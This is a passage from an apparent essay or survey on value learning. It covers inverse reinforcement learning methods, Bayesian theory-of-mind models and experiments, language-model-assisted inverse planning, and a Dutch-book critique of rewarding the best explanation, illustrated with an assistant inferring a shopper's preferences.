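If rewards can depend on moves as well as cells, the same behaviour has yet another explanation. Engineers often use reward shaping, which means adjusting a reward by hand until a system behaves as they want. One kind of shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each cell s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole game the additions cancel, except for −Φ of the starting cell, which the player can't affect.

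If the original reward is 1 for the last cell and Φ is the long-run values 0.5, 1 and 2, then after shaping every press of the right key earns 0. Pressing left earns −0.25 in the first cell, −0.75 in the second and −0.5 in the third. The player seems to have no interest in the last cell and merely to dislike going left. This player behaves identically to one who wants to reach the last cell.

### Picking one reward from many

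Ng and Russell needed a way to choose among the rewards that fit. Their rule looks for a reward that makes the observed action much better than the next best one, and subtracts a penalty for large rewards, which encourages the program to set most of them to zero. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. In the three-cell game the rule maximises

(V₂ − V₁) + (V₃ − V₁) + (V₃ − V₂) − λ(|R₁| + |R₂| + |R₃|),

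which equals 3R₃ − R₂ − 2R₁ minus the penalty. If every reward must lie between −1 and 1, the answer depends on λ:

| Penalty λ | Rewards for cells 1, 2 and 3 | What the player seems to want |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | −1, −1, 1 | To be in the last cell and in neither of the others |
| Between 1 and 2 | −1, 0, 1 | To be in the last cell and, failing that, out of the first |
| Between 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 1 | To be in the last cell |
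| Above 3 | 0, 0, 0 | Nothing |

The player has done the same thing in all four rows. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) describe Ng and Russell's practice of making λ large but stopping before every reward drops to zero. Here that means choosing a λ just below 3, which gives the answer most people would give, that the player wants to reach the last cell. That answer came from a preference for the simplest reward that still explains something, since the behaviour did not determine it.

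### Matching the expert without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng avoid the choice. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. A policy's expected total reward is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, which measure how often each feature is expected to occur, with later occurrences discounted. If the learner's feature expectations match the expert's, the learner gets as much reward as the expert whatever the weights are.

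If each cell in the three-cell game is a feature and the counter starts in the first cell, the player's discounted visit counts for the three cells are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Any policy with the same counts earns the same total discounted reward as the player's, whether the player is rewarded for being in the last cell or penalised for being in the first.

The algorithm starts with a random policy. Each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the expert a lead greater than a small number ε. Abbeel and Ng prove that this takes a limited number of rounds, and that some mixture of the policies found then performs within ε of the expert. They also say that the algorithm may never recover the expert's true reward.

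This trade-off works very well for copying a good driver. For value learning, it gives up much of what made the reward attractive, because the guarantee covers only the environment in which the expert gave the demonstration. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) criticises most earlier work in the field on these grounds, since it aimed to mimic optimal behaviour in the environments presented rather than to generalise to new tasks. Ben's assistant may match his feature counts in one shop and still be wrong about what he would want in another.

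### Allowing for mistakes

Real drivers sometimes take a poor route, and then no reward may make all their trips optimal except one of zero everywhere. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let a reward make good routes probable instead of certain. When the outcome of each action is predictable, as on a road map, the probability of a route is

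P(route) = exp(θ · f) / Z.

Here f lists the route's features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and θ lists the reward for each. Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all available routes, so the probabilities add up to one. This is the Boltzmann choice model applied to whole routes instead of single actions.

Ziebart and colleagues derive the formula from the principle of maximum entropy. Many sets of route probabilities would match the drivers' average feature counts. The principle is to choose the set that spreads probability most evenly, since any other would favour some routes for reasons not based on the features. A program then finds θ by raising the reward for any feature that the drivers use more than the model predicts and lowering it for any they use less.

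Under this model the zero reward no longer fits, because setting θ to zero makes all routes equally probable, and taxi drivers clearly favour some over others. The zero reward passed Ng and Russell's test only because it permits every kind of behaviour, and a hypothesis must do more than permit the observed behaviour to satisfy Peirce's schema.

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir assign probabilities to many candidate reward functions. The learner starts with a prior over these functions and updates it by Bayes' rule as it watches the expert. The likelihood comes from applying the Boltzmann model to the long-run value of each action.

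Suppose a learner sees the player press right once in each of the three cells. With β at 1, the probability of those presses is about 0.24 if the last cell is worth 1 to the player, and 0.125 if the reward is zero everywhere. If the learner starts with even odds between these two rewards, five such rounds bring the odds to about 25 to 1 against the zero reward.

The learner can't distinguish a player who wants the last cell from one who dislikes going left, however many rounds it observes. The two rewards differ only by shaping, which changes the value of both keys in a cell by the same amount, so each press has the same probability under both rewards. If the learner starts with one reward three times as probable as the other, that ratio will be the same after a million presses.

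### Ambiguities that more environments can remove

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh point out that multiplying all of an agent's rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes what an optimal agent does. It is like quoting a price in cents instead of dollars. The first and third rows of the table above differ only in this way, because doubling (0, 0, 1) and subtracting 1 from each entry gives (−1, −1, 1). The player who seemed to hate two of the cells is the same as the player who merely wanted the third. (Once the learner allows for mistakes, the scale does matter, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. The learner then can't tell strong desires from a steady hand.)

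The second row describes a different player. A game designer could test whether the player fits that description by building a wall in front of the last cell and putting the counter in the first cell. A player with rewards (−1, 0, 1) will move to the second cell and stay there, while a player with rewards (0, 0, 1) has no reason to move. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity experimental because a new environment can remove it.

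They prove that a learner that can design any environment needs only a few. It first has the agent choose between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. Then, for each other state, it offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. Suppose the last cell is the best and the first is the worst. If the player would rather stay in the second cell than take an even chance of the other two, the second cell is worth more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The next gamble can then offer a 75% chance of the best cell. Each gamble halves the range of possible values, so ten fix the value to within about a thousandth. The learner can test all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the allowed error.

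Amin and Singh tried a more limited version in simulated mazes of 100 squares, where the learner could only move walls. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the best result from Ng and Russell's rule was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. After 25 mazes, each picked to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 at best when the 25 mazes were picked at random.

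New environments can also expose some shaped rewards. If the designer swaps the keys, a player who wants the last cell will start pressing left, while a player who dislikes pressing the left key will keep pressing right and end up in the first cell. Swapping the keys won't reveal a dislike of moving backwards along the row. A shaped reward that depends on the counter's movement instead of the keys gives the same best behaviour in every version of the game with the same discount factor, so the difference doesn't matter for predicting an optimal player. Amin and Singh's proof avoids the issue because it covers only rewards attached to states.

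No number of environments can rule out the zero reward for an optimal agent, because any behaviour is optimal for an agent who cares about nothing. Amin and Singh reasonably ask the learner to identify rewards only for agents who do care about something. A psychologist can rebuild a mouse's maze, but nobody can offer a person real gambles on the survival of the tiger, and Amin and Singh themselves think it unrealistic that a learner could change a person's environment at will. Their proof also needs an agent who never makes mistakes. When people make systematic mistakes, they create a harder kind of ambiguity, which new environments may not remove.

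### Judgments about explanation inside the algorithms

IRL researchers usually present their selection rules as technical devices for making an ill-posed problem solvable, but Amin and Singh explicitly describe much of the earlier work as a search for heuristics for judging which rewards better explain behaviour. They say Ng and Russell chose a wide margin because it gives the strongest explanation of what the agent did.

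The rules correspond closely to the virtues that philosophers list. A wide margin favours rewards under which the person had a lot to lose by acting differently, so the behaviour is to be expected. The penalty λ favours simpler rewards. Maximum entropy keeps a model from favouring a route ad hoc, and a Bayesian prior can favour rewards that fit what people already know about drivers or shoppers. Harman left open how much weight to give simplicity, but anyone who runs Ng and Russell's program has to decide by choosing a value for λ.

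Defenders of IRL can reply that this is a strength, because λ is a number that anyone can change before running the program again, whereas a philosopher's sense that one explanation is simpler than another may be hard to pin down. Amin and Singh tried different values of λ with their mazes. When λ was close to 1, the inferred rewards collapsed towards zero, and at much smaller values the results hardly changed.

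Researchers can also test the rules against each other. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They trained several models on a fifth of the usable trips and gave each model the start and end points of the other 7,403 trips. The maximum entropy model's most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 77.3% for a Bayesian-style model that applies the Boltzmann formula at each junction, 75.3% for a maximum-margin method, and 72.4% for a model in which drivers take the fastest route. The gains are modest but statistically significant.

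This test bears on a disagreement about how a model should divide probability among routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The junction-by-junction model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. Maximum entropy gives each a third. Ziebart and colleagues consider the 50/25/25 split a defect, partly because the probabilities change on the return trip. However, readers who remember the second jar of plum jam may feel that two nearly identical routes shouldn't count as two full options. Intuition doesn't settle this, but the taxi data favour maximum entropy, at least for drivers in Pittsburgh.

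The defenders' reply works only when rival rules lead to different predictions, so it doesn't help with two rewards that predict the same routes. If a learner picks the wrong one, researchers can see the mistake in a simulation, where they set the true reward, but not in data from real drivers, whose true rewards nobody knows.

### Learning several values and their weights

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) ran such a simulation. They replaced the single reward function with several, one for each named value, such as efficiency or sustainability. A person's "value system" is the set of weights they give to these values. The aim was to recover rewards that people can read and discuss, unlike a bare score for each road.

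In their example, a driver can cross the city centre, which scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, or take a motorway that scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability values the first route at −5.6 and the second at −5.4. She therefore takes the motorway, the less efficient route, even though efficiency matters more to her.

The program learns in two stages. First, it learns what each value means in practice from pairs of action sequences, each labelled with a number for how much better one sequence serves the value. It trains a neural network to give rewards that reproduce those comparisons. Then it uses a version of maximum entropy IRL to find the weights on the values that best reproduce a particular agent's observed behaviour.

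The researchers tested this on two simulated tasks. In Firefighters, an agent in a burning high-rise balances professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible). In Roadworld, drivers choose routes through 714 road segments in Shanghai according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The first stage worked well in both tasks, though it needed thousands of comparisons for each value. When the researchers combined the learned values using various weights, the result ranked random pairs of action sequences correctly more than 98% of the time in Firefighters and every time in Roadworld.

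The second stage recovered the firefighters' weights to within 0.002. In Roadworld, the program reproduced the drivers' route choices exactly but got some of the weights wrong. The last column shows how often the program correctly predicted which of two random routes a driver would prefer.

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
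| 1, 0, 0 | 0.941, 0.004, 0.055 | 99.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fast roads also tend to save fuel, so a driver who cares only about time and comfort behaves much like one who also cares a little about sustainability. The driver in the last row gives sustainability no weight, but the program assigns it a weight of 0.148. This makes no difference on the roads she already uses. Suppose a new route is just as comfortable, saves four units of fuel and takes one extra unit of time, on the scales used in the simulation. By the learned weights it is better by 4 × 0.148 − 0.447 = 0.145, but by her real weights it is worse by 0.67. An assistant that had predicted all her journeys correctly would therefore recommend a route she likes less.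 Amin and Singh's remedy applies here, since watching her choose between routes where the faster one uses more fuel would correct the weights.

The method also assumes a lot about people. Somebody must list the relevant values in advance, and everyone in the society must understand them in roughly the same way. Each person must combine the values as a weighted sum with no negative weights. Anything else, such as personal needs, may decide a choice only when the values tie. The researchers acknowledge these limits and have not yet tested the method on real people making sequences of decisions. In the Firefighters test, they also gave the program each agent's full policy instead of a sample of its behaviour, and they generated that policy with the same model of noisy choice that the program uses to interpret it. The near-perfect weights therefore show that the program can recover an agent's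 weights from a full policy when its model of choice is correct, which is easier than working out what a real firefighter cares about.

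## The Bayesian theory of mind view: weigh beliefs and desires together

The simulated drivers in Roadworld choose routes as if they knew every road, but real drivers don't. A woman may take the slow road home only because she wrongly thinks the fast one is closed. Inverse reinforcement learning in its usual forms would infer that she prefers slow roads. Bayesian theory of mind allows for her mistake because it infers her beliefs and desires together.

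"Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what other people think and want. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people do this by using a rough mental model of how a rational agent plans in reverse. Planning leads from beliefs and desires to actions, and an onlooker works back from the actions to the beliefs and desires. The paper compares this with vision, in which a viewer works back from an image to a scene, the reverse of computer graphics. Babies seem to have the beginnings of this skill. In experiments the paper cites, infants between six and twelve months old expected a moving shape to keep taking the most efficient path to its goal after the obstacles changed.

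The assumption of rationality also helps with plan recognition, where Charniak and Goldman had to guess how probable each action was given each goal. If people mostly choose efficient means to their ends, a program can calculate those probabilities, even for a setting where it has no record of how people behaved before.

### From the world to the action, and back

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) breaks the process that produces an action into three steps. A person perceives what is in view, then combines it with what she already believed to form a new belief. She then plans actions that should get her what she wants with little effort if that new belief is true.

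To run the steps backwards for a single action, an observer uses Bayes' rule:

Pr(B₀, B₁, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". In Ben's case, S is the situation (which cans are where), P is what he sees, B₀ is what he believed before he looked, B₁ is what he believes afterwards, D is what he wants, and A is the reach for the can. Starting from the right, the formula multiplies the prior probability of S, B₀ and D by the probability that he would see P in that situation, then by the probability that seeing P would leave him with belief B₁, and finally by the probability that someone with that belief and desire would do A. This last factor includes the planning. To compute it, the model calculates how well each action would serve D if B₁ were true, subtracts a small penalty for every step, and applies the Boltzmann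 choice model to the result.

### Ben's can, with numbers

Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.1 that Ben wants anchovies and 0.9 that he wants tuna. He misreads the label 5% of the time, whatever he wants, and he always takes the can that he believes holds what he wants. That leaves four possibilities:

| What Ben wants | How he reads the label | What he takes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
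| Anchovies | Correctly | Anchovies | 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 |
| Anchovies | Wrongly | Tuna | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 |
| Tuna | Correctly | Tuna | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 |
| Tuna | Wrongly | Anchovies | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 |

He takes the anchovies, which rules out the two middle rows. The other two add up to 0.14, so the probability that he wants anchovies is 0.095 / 0.14 = 0.68. If the assistant knows that he dislikes anchovies, it might start with a prior of 0.01 instead of 0.1. The two rows then come to 0.0095 and 0.0495, and a mistake becomes the more likely explanation, with a probability of 0.84. The two explanations are equally likely when the prior probability that he wants anchovies equals the chance of misreading, which is 0.05 here.

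With the original prior, the reach also raises the probability that Ben misread the label, from 0.05 to 0.045 / 0.14 = 0.32. Evidence about his beliefs also affects what the assistant should infer about his desires. Suppose the assistant had seen him hold the can up to the light and study it, which lowers the prior probability of a misreading to 0.01. The probability that he wants anchovies, given the reach, then rises from 0.68 to 0.92, even though the assistant has no new direct evidence about his tastes.

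The next Thursday, Ben takes anchovies again. If he misreads labels independently each week, two mistakes in a row are very unlikely, and the probability that he wants anchovies rises to 0.98. But if he has a lasting false belief about which can is which, he would take the wrong one every week, so the second Thursday adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.68. The Boltzmann model on its own does not represent such a belief, so repeated mistakes lead to wrong inferences about what he wants.

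### How much of this is inverse reinforcement learning?

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) cites a 2019 paper by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger for the view that theory of mind is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning. On this view, an observer infers a person's rewards from actions that are optimal given her beliefs. Ramachandran and Amir's inverse reinforcement learner already applied Bayes' rule to Boltzmann choices. If a person can see everything that matters, her beliefs match the facts, and Bayesian theory of mind does the same calculation as their learner.

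The two approaches differ when the person being observed can't see everything, because the program must then infer her beliefs as well as her desires. The researchers also had different goals. Abbeel and Ng wanted a program to drive as well as the expert, whereas Baker and his co-authors wanted a program to judge people as other people do, so they compared its judgments with those of human onlookers.

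### Mazes and food trucks

In 2009, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of an "alien" crossing a small maze towards one of three marked goals, A, B or C. Each animation stopped partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. The model assumed the alien knew the whole maze, so it inferred only the alien's goal.

Some of the mazes had a wall with a gap in it. An alien that walked around the wall was probably not heading for B, because the gap offered a shorter route there. People accordingly rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the alien's latest steps pointed equally towards both. The best version of the model, in which aliens occasionally change goals, reproduced this pattern. Across all 99 animations, its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings.

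That figure is less impressive given that a rule of thumb, which assumes the alien is heading for whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96. The two methods agree on most paths, and the rule's large errors all came from mazes with a gap. When 16 people saw longer stretches of the paths and judged what the alien's goal had been earlier, the model reached 0.95 and the rule 0.91. A version of the model in which aliens never change their goals reached only 0.57.

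In the food-truck experiments of 2017, people inferred beliefs as well as desires from a person's movements. A hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck parked nearby. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the other parking space, which has a Lebanese truck in it. He then goes back and eats at the Korean truck. People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had hoped to find the Mexican truck, even though it never appears in the scene.

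Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Korean lunch is worth 5 to him, a Mexican one is worth 10, and each leg of the walk subtracts 1. If he thinks the Mexican truck is there with probability q, the detour is worth 9q + 3(1 − q), which exceeds 5 when q is more than a third. If Mexican food is worth only 7 to him, the detour is worthwhile only when q is more than two thirds. The same walk could therefore reflect a strong preference for Mexican food with a low expectation of finding the truck, or a weaker preference with a higher expectation. An onlooker who knows how often the truck comes to campus learns much more from the walk about how strongly he prefers Mexican food.

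For 73 such scenes, Baker and colleagues asked 16 people to rate how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed at the start. In a second experiment, 176 people in the United States knew the student's preferences (Afghan over Burmese over Colombian) but couldn't see the food carts. They had to work out from his path where each cart stood. When he looked at the north space, went on to look at the west one and then returned to the north, people concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart was in the west, evidently closed. The table shows how closely the full model and three simpler ones correlated with people's average judgments.

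| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Rule based on the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model in the second row is the closest to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Because it doesn't allow for false beliefs, it can't explain well why anyone would walk towards a truck that isn't there, and its estimates of desires are worse too. The movement rule does surprisingly well on beliefs, but it needed ten weights fitted to people's answers. It needed another 48 for the second experiment, where it still fell well short.

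### What it is worth to agree with onlookers

These correlations are evidence about the onlookers. The student is a triangle on a screen with no real preference for any lunch, so people's judgments in the first experiment could not be right or wrong. Baker and his co-authors also set β, the measure of how rational the student is, to the value that best fitted people's ratings, and they left out five scenes in which no rational student would have walked as this one did. The results support the claim that people *treat* others as roughly rational when they explain simple movements.

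Baker and colleagues suggest that walking to food is an ancient skill that people may well plan efficiently, so onlookers who assume efficient planning would usually reach true conclusions. But people may extend that assumption to matters in which nobody plans well. Experiments in which people break the rules of rational choice are compelling, they point out, because the results surprise us. They take that surprise as perhaps the best evidence that our intuitive theory of minds assumes rationality, even where people are not rational.

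A value learner that copies human judgments can also copy their mistakes. If most onlookers assume that a grown man can read a label, a model that perfectly predicts their judgments will conclude that Ben likes anchovies. Copying human judgment is still useful when Ben waves an empty tuna can at the assistant, because he expects it to understand him as a person would. But to test whether an inference is true, researchers need cases in which they know the person's goal.

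### People who don't think far ahead

Researchers know an agent's true goal when they program the agent themselves. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) did this in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* to study failure. A Boltzmann agent has worked out the best plan for every situation but sometimes slips while carrying it out. People often go wrong earlier, because they stop planning too soon. For example, a shopper who wants tuna might spend his last coins on mayonnaise and then be unable to pay for the tuna.

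In this model, the agent looks for a plan but gives up after considering a limited, randomly drawn number of possible situations. It then heads for the most promising situation it found, and plans again when it gets there or when something unexpected happens. The search is also a little random, so the agent sometimes pursues a poor idea.

Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) inverts this model to infer a person's goal from her actions. It starts with many hypotheses, each pairing a goal with the beginning of a plan. After every action, it extends only the plans that have run out, gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the action, and discards unlikely ones. It can restore a discarded goal if later actions support it. SIPS is fast enough to make these inferences as the person acts because it doesn't compute a complete plan for every goal in advance.

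Zhi-Xuan and her co-authors compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL on four tasks. In one, an agent collects a gem from a maze of locked doors, where each key can be used only once. In another, it stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. The percentages are how often each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter and after three quarters of the agent's actions.

| Task and number of possible goals | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL that knows the paths in advance |
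|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 | 53%, 67% | 33%, 92% | 42%, 86% |
| Doors, Keys & Gems, 3 | 74%, 74% | 33%, 33% | 44%, 80% |
| Block Words, 5 | 78%, 91% | 42%, 56% | 73%, 96% |
| Intrusion Detection, 20 | 65%, 87% | 5%, 5% | 94%, 100% |

In two of the tasks, ordinary Bayesian IRL does no better than guessing because it couldn't finish calculating the best behaviour for so many possible situations. The last column shows its results when it is given the situations that will come up in advance, which is unrealistic but removes this problem. Bayesian IRL then overtakes SIPS on every task by the three-quarter mark, so a large part of SIPS's advantage is that it needs less computation. SIPS still leads in three of the four tasks early on, when an assistant can still help.

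SIPS also had an advantage in these tests, because the agents that made mistakes planned in just the way it assumes. Paths from five human players were a fairer test. On those, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% of the time with the blocks, which suggests that the model is a usable approximation of how people plan, at least in small puzzles.

SIPS's inferences about failures are also closer to people's. In a pilot study, eight people guessed the agent's goal along ten paths, six of which involved poor plans or outright failure. Their average guesses correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of Bayesian IRL, even with its advance knowledge. Bayesian IRL assumes a Boltzmann agent, which is so prone to slips that turning back hardly counts as evidence. When the player returned for a forgotten key, Bayesian IRL therefore still favoured the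 gem the player had just walked away from.

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested a fuller version with 18 people and 16 paths through the same kind of maze. In the most telling path, the agent uses its only key on the first of the doors that guard the red gem. People recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as that door opened, though they could see that the agent would never reach it. The Boltzmann model instead lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of a yellow one, which the agent could still get. Over all the paths, the new model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with people's.

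It also allows for two other kinds of mistake. An agent may act by accident, as when it drops a block in the wrong place, or may briefly muddle the goal itself and spell "paer" for "pear". Simpler models did slightly better on maze paths where the only errors were accidental steps, as expected, since they allow only for random slips. The designers still specify the kinds of mistake. None of these programs learns a particular person's biases from data, and all of them choose from a short list of possible goals.

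### Letting a language model build the person

People had to write each of these models by hand, including its trucks, walls and keys. In 2025, several groups used language models to write them instead, but still used Bayes' rule for the inference.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, went furthest. In their system, LIRAS, a language model that can also process images (Gemini 2.0 Flash) takes in the instructions and pictures that human participants saw. It writes a small program that describes the world, what the agent can see and what it might want. A separate program, an extension of SIPS, then inverts that model. The researchers tried it on the food trucks and on an experiment by Jara-Ettinger and colleagues from 2016, in which an astronaut crosses various kinds of terrain to a space station and may pick up packages on the way.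 Onlookers judge how much he values each package and how costly he finds each terrain. If he leaves a package lying, he may not want it, or he may hate the ground around it. These are the correlations with people's average judgments:

| System | Trucks: beliefs | Trucks: desires | Astronaut: rewards | Astronaut: costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIRAS | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| LIRAS, but the language model does the inference | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
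| OpenAI o3 alone | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o alone | −0.03 | 0.15 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The second row is the most informative because it shows that the language model couldn't infer the agent's mental states from its actions, even with a complete description of the world and the agent. The reasoning model o3 did much better than the other plain models. It beat LIRAS at inferring terrain costs and did slightly better on two of five variants of the gem maze. LIRAS's task is easier than it would be in a kitchen, since its pictures are neat grids and the instructions state every rule.

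Gelpí and colleagues divide the work differently. Their language model lists hypotheses about what a person prefers and estimates how probable each action would be under each of them, and ordinary arithmetic does the updating. They tried it on a relative of the food trucks in which someone walks towards a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed and settles for Chinese food. Given 20 hypotheses, the system put 48.4% of its probability on the sensible one, that the person likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. The same model, GPT-4o, put 1.2% on it when it simply answered the question. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person walked away anyway, the system's figure fell to 0.3%, as it should. Taking the arithmetic away from the language model helped some smaller models a great deal and made no difference to GPT-4o. (The system's predictions also had a correlation of 0.94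 with an ideal Bayesian observer's. No people took that test, so the number says nothing direct about human judgment.)

The MMToM-QA question set comes closer to testing whether the answers are true. Its videos show a simulated person searching a flat for household objects, and the simulator records her actual goal. Each question offers two answers. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to score how probable each of her actions would be under either answer. The scores accumulate, so if each of five actions is twice as probable under one answer as under the other, the odds become 32 to 1. The researchers use Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and adjust its probabilities by the amount that special training changed those of a small model. The method answered 81.3% of the questions correctly,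 compared with 93.0% for people.

*Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures. Its system, PIP-ToM, keeps a separate record of what each character could have seen or heard, and uses it to raise or lower the scores in an inverse-planning calculation. The paper compares PIP-ToM with plain language models and with AutoToM, an earlier system that automatically chooses which beliefs and goals to model.

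| System | Questions about beliefs | Questions about goals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 55.67% | 32.33% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 98.00% | 49.67% |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 96.67% | 69.33% |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 99.67% | 90.33% |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 99.67% | 91.33% |
| People | 97.50% | 88.50% |

GPT-5.4 needs little help with belief questions, but it does no better than chance on goal questions. Some models used alone do far worse. On goal questions in which the person's beliefs change as she searches, Gelpí and colleagues report 2.7% accuracy for GPT-4 alone and 80.4% with their method. Guessing would score about 50% on these two-choice questions, so the 2.7% reflects a consistent mistake about how searching relates to wanting. Liao and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5.4, and later ones may do better.

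Liao and colleagues showed why the separate records matter by moving an object in 50 stories while a character wasn't looking. Without the records, their system always correctly identified where the object was, but it correctly identified where the character *thought* it was only 22% of the time. With the records, that figure rose to 99%. Ben's assistant needs separate records for the same reason, since it must not assume that Ben has read the label on his can just because the assistant has.

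A small trial by Gelpí and colleagues comes closer to inferring values than finding a mislaid object does. Carol wants to book a restaurant for Alice's birthday and has seen Alice choose food four times. Three of those times, illness, location or a lack of options kept Alice from anything she really liked, and once she chose Thai. A language model alone put 62% of its probability on a taste for plain or comforting food. With inverse planning, the system took the circumstances into account and put 37% on Alice's real favourites, Thai and Indian, compared with 5% for the language model alone. It could consider Indian food although Alice had never ordered it. Alice was a language model whose tastes the researchers already knew.

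## Does explaining add anything to Bayesian updating?

When Ben took the anchovies, Bayes' rule gave a probability of 0.68 that he wanted them. The calculation needed the rate at which he misreads labels and a prior probability for each taste, but nobody had to judge which explanation was better. If Bayes' rule is enough to infer what people value, a value learner doesn't need inference to the best explanation as a separate method.

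One way to give explanation some work is to reward it. Douven (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, studies a rule that adds a bonus for the best explanation. After evidence E, the new probability of a hypothesis H is

[Pr(E | H) × Pr(H) + bonus(H)] / Σ [Pr(E | Hᵢ) × Pr(Hᵢ) + bonus(Hᵢ)].

Only the hypothesis that best explains E gets a fixed bonus, c. When c is zero, this is Bayes' rule. Douven sets c at 0.05 in his main comparison. Ben's reach is just what one would expect if he wants anchovies, so that hypothesis gets the bonus. This raises its probability from the 0.095 / 0.14 = 0.68 given by Bayes' rule to 0.145 / 0.19 = 0.76.

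### Van Fraassen's dilemma

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen rejected this rule in 1989. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that any probabilistic rule that rewards good explanations is redundant if it always gives the same answers as Bayes' rule. If it gives different answers, he argued, anyone who follows it will accept a series of bets that each look fair at the time but together lose money whatever happens. He took the argument about bets from another philosopher, David Lewis.

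Suppose the assistant uses the bonus of 0.05, and a bookmaker knows this. The assistant trades at any price that matches its current probabilities.

1. Before Ben reaches for a can, the assistant sells the bookmaker a ticket that pays £100 if Ben wants anchovies. They agree to cancel the sale if he takes tuna. The probability that he wants anchovies, given that he takes them, is 0.095 / 0.14, so the fair price is £67.86.
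2. The assistant also pays 70p for a ticket that pays £5 if Ben takes anchovies. This is fair too, since the probability is 0.14.
3. Ben takes the anchovies. The bonus raises the probability that he wants them to 0.763, so the £100 ticket is now worth £76.32 to the assistant, and it buys the ticket back at that price.

The assistant has lost £8.46 on the large ticket and made £4.30 on the small one, so it is down £4.16 whatever Ben wants. If Ben takes tuna instead, the large sale does not go ahead and the assistant is down 70p. The bookmaker has to know the assistant's rule but needs no inside knowledge of Ben's tastes. The scheme would fail against an assistant that used Bayes' rule, because the ticket would still be worth £67.86 to it at the third step.

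Douven replies that a foreseeable loss is not always a reason to avoid something. People who eat in restaurants know they will have to pay, but they go because they get something for their money. Similarly, a rule that gives a bonus to the best explanation might be worth the losses it leads to.

He also notes that a learner can avoid the trap by looking ahead before it bets. An assistant that foresaw the third step could refuse to buy the ticket back. But if the bookmaker lowers the price by a penny, buying is a good deal by the assistant's own probabilities. It would be strange to want a rule if avoiding the trap means acting against the probability the rule has just produced.

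### Ordering or asking

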